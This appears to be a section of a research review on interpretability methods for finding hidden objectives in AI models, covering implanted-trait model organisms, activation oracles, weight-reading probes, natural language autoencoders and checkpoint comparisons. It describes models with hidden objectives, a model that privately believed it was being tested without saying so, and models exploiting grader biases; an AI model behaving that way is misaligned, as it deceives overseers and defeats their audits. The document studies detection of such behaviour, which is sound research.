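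Szablewski and colleagues used four tools, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using the oracle found the right trait in the directly trained models 41.1% of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models to imitate the outputs of these models. The new models showed the traits about as often, but the investigator's success rate fell to 16.3%, and to 5.6% when the imitated model had learned its trait through DPO.

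Most model organisms get their trait from extra training at the end. Szablewski and colleagues used a more realistic method. They changed part of the data in a model's original DPO training, so that it learned the trait along with everything else. For each trait, these models were among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering. So if a tool finds nothing in an ordinary model, that is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective. However, the models in this study had only about a billion parameters, and larger models with more serious traits might give different results.

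Implanting a trait can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a good model organism should show the trait, keep its general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and activations. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's activations make more likely. The trait was easier to find with the lens in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

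This seems to conflict with the finding that realistic training often makes traits harder to detect. But a model can be realistic in its training history without being realistic in its abilities, and the logit lens can respond differently from other tools. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

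Setting q = 1 keeps the full trait, and setting q = 0 restores the original model. A value in between can keep much of the trait with less damage.

### Can anyone read a goal from the weights?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a network contains a goal that a probe could find. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard's explanation is that so many different weights can implement the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

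For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the task is to multiply by either 6 or −6. The settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) solve the first task, and (2, −3) and (−2, 3) solve the second. No weighted sum of a and b separates the two pairs, so a linear classifier cannot tell from the raw weights which task the network does. But anyone can tell immediately by multiplying a by b, or by running the network on the number 1.

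Other networks have been easier to interpret. In *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025), a simple statistical method called naive Bayes was 72% accurate at identifying what a network had learned to classify, compared with 10% by chance. Logistic regression, a linear method, scored exactly 10% on the same networks, so someone who tried only that method would have concluded that the weights revealed nothing about this.

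Language models can sometimes read weights too. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a model received the weights of small game-playing networks and had to give a network's move after each of 15 possible histories. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude identified three of four Atari games from the weights of networks trained to play them, although it also drew on what it remembered about the games. But in *Mixed Signals* (2026), no model could tell what networks trained on brain and heart recordings had learned to do. Claude Opus usually recognised the dataset and guessed its best-known task.

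Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment therefore shows only that their classifiers failed on their networks. Reading a task from weights may still be possible. Their experiment also tested whether a network's training task can be identified, which is different from identifying the objective it represents. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents all had the same training task, so identifying that task would not reveal whether an agent pursues the coin or the end wall. Researchers can also find a goal in one network even if it looks different in others, and Mini and colleagues needed only the channels of the agent they were studying.

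Their philosophical argument is harder to answer. A mouse might search for something yellow without representing cheese, and whether its goal is cheese would then depend partly on what is yellow in its surroundings. They also cite research on real mice, whose brains seem to track progress through a task rather than a specific goal. A network could work like this too, so it may still have a behavioural objective even if researchers fail to find a represented one.

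### Translating activations into words

Large AI companies have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks completely, which has proved difficult, to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

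Translating activations into text has proved more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One learns to describe an activation in text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A better reconstruction implies that the description contains more of the activation's information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

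Lindsey expects such tools to become more important because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic uses some of them to monitor its models but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

A translation such as "the model wants to please the grader" would suggest a goal to test, but would not establish that the model has that goal. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true. Researchers would still have to change the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changed as the description predicts.

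### Testing before and after a transition

Most of these tests examine a finished network. It helps to run them on checkpoints from before and after a transition, because many tools work better when the model can be compared with a similar one that lacks the trait. Szablewski and colleagues found this with activation oracles, for example. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and finds that this helps auditors discover hidden behaviours. For a transition during training, the earlier checkpoint can serve as the original.

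Bush and colleagues did something similar for plans. They saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training and trained new probes on each one. They also counted how many more levels, out of 1,000, the player solved when it had to wait five moves before acting. The better the probes decoded a plan, the more the player gained from waiting. This links the plan inside the network to an ability that appeared during training.

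A similar experiment for a goal could use an agent that learns to navigate mazes before it starts to pursue the cheese. At each checkpoint, researchers would try to decode the cheese's position, edit it, and see whether the agent went to the new place. Around a sudden fall in regret, they might find:

| Before the fall | After the fall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can decode the position. | Edits redirect the agent. | The network has learned to represent the cheese and use its position. |
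| The position is decodable, but edits have no effect. | Edits redirect the agent. | The network has begun to use information it already had. |
| Edits redirect the agent. | Edits redirect the agent equally well. | The agent was already pursuing the cheese and has improved in some other way. |

The agent would need to be able to reach the new places at both checkpoints, or the researchers could mistake a lack of skill for the lack of a goal. They would also need to search again at each checkpoint for where the network represents the cheese's position, because a function can move to different parts of a network during training, as Xu found with induction heads.

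Mini and colleagues examined finished agents, and Bush and colleagues used checkpoints to study plans, so neither study dates when a goal appeared in this way. Sheshadri and colleagues' hidden-objective replication would be a convenient place to try this in a language model, because they know what each stage of training taught the model. If suppressing their feature reduced the model's exploitation of biases after the second stage but not before it, that would be evidence of when the model began to use the feature.
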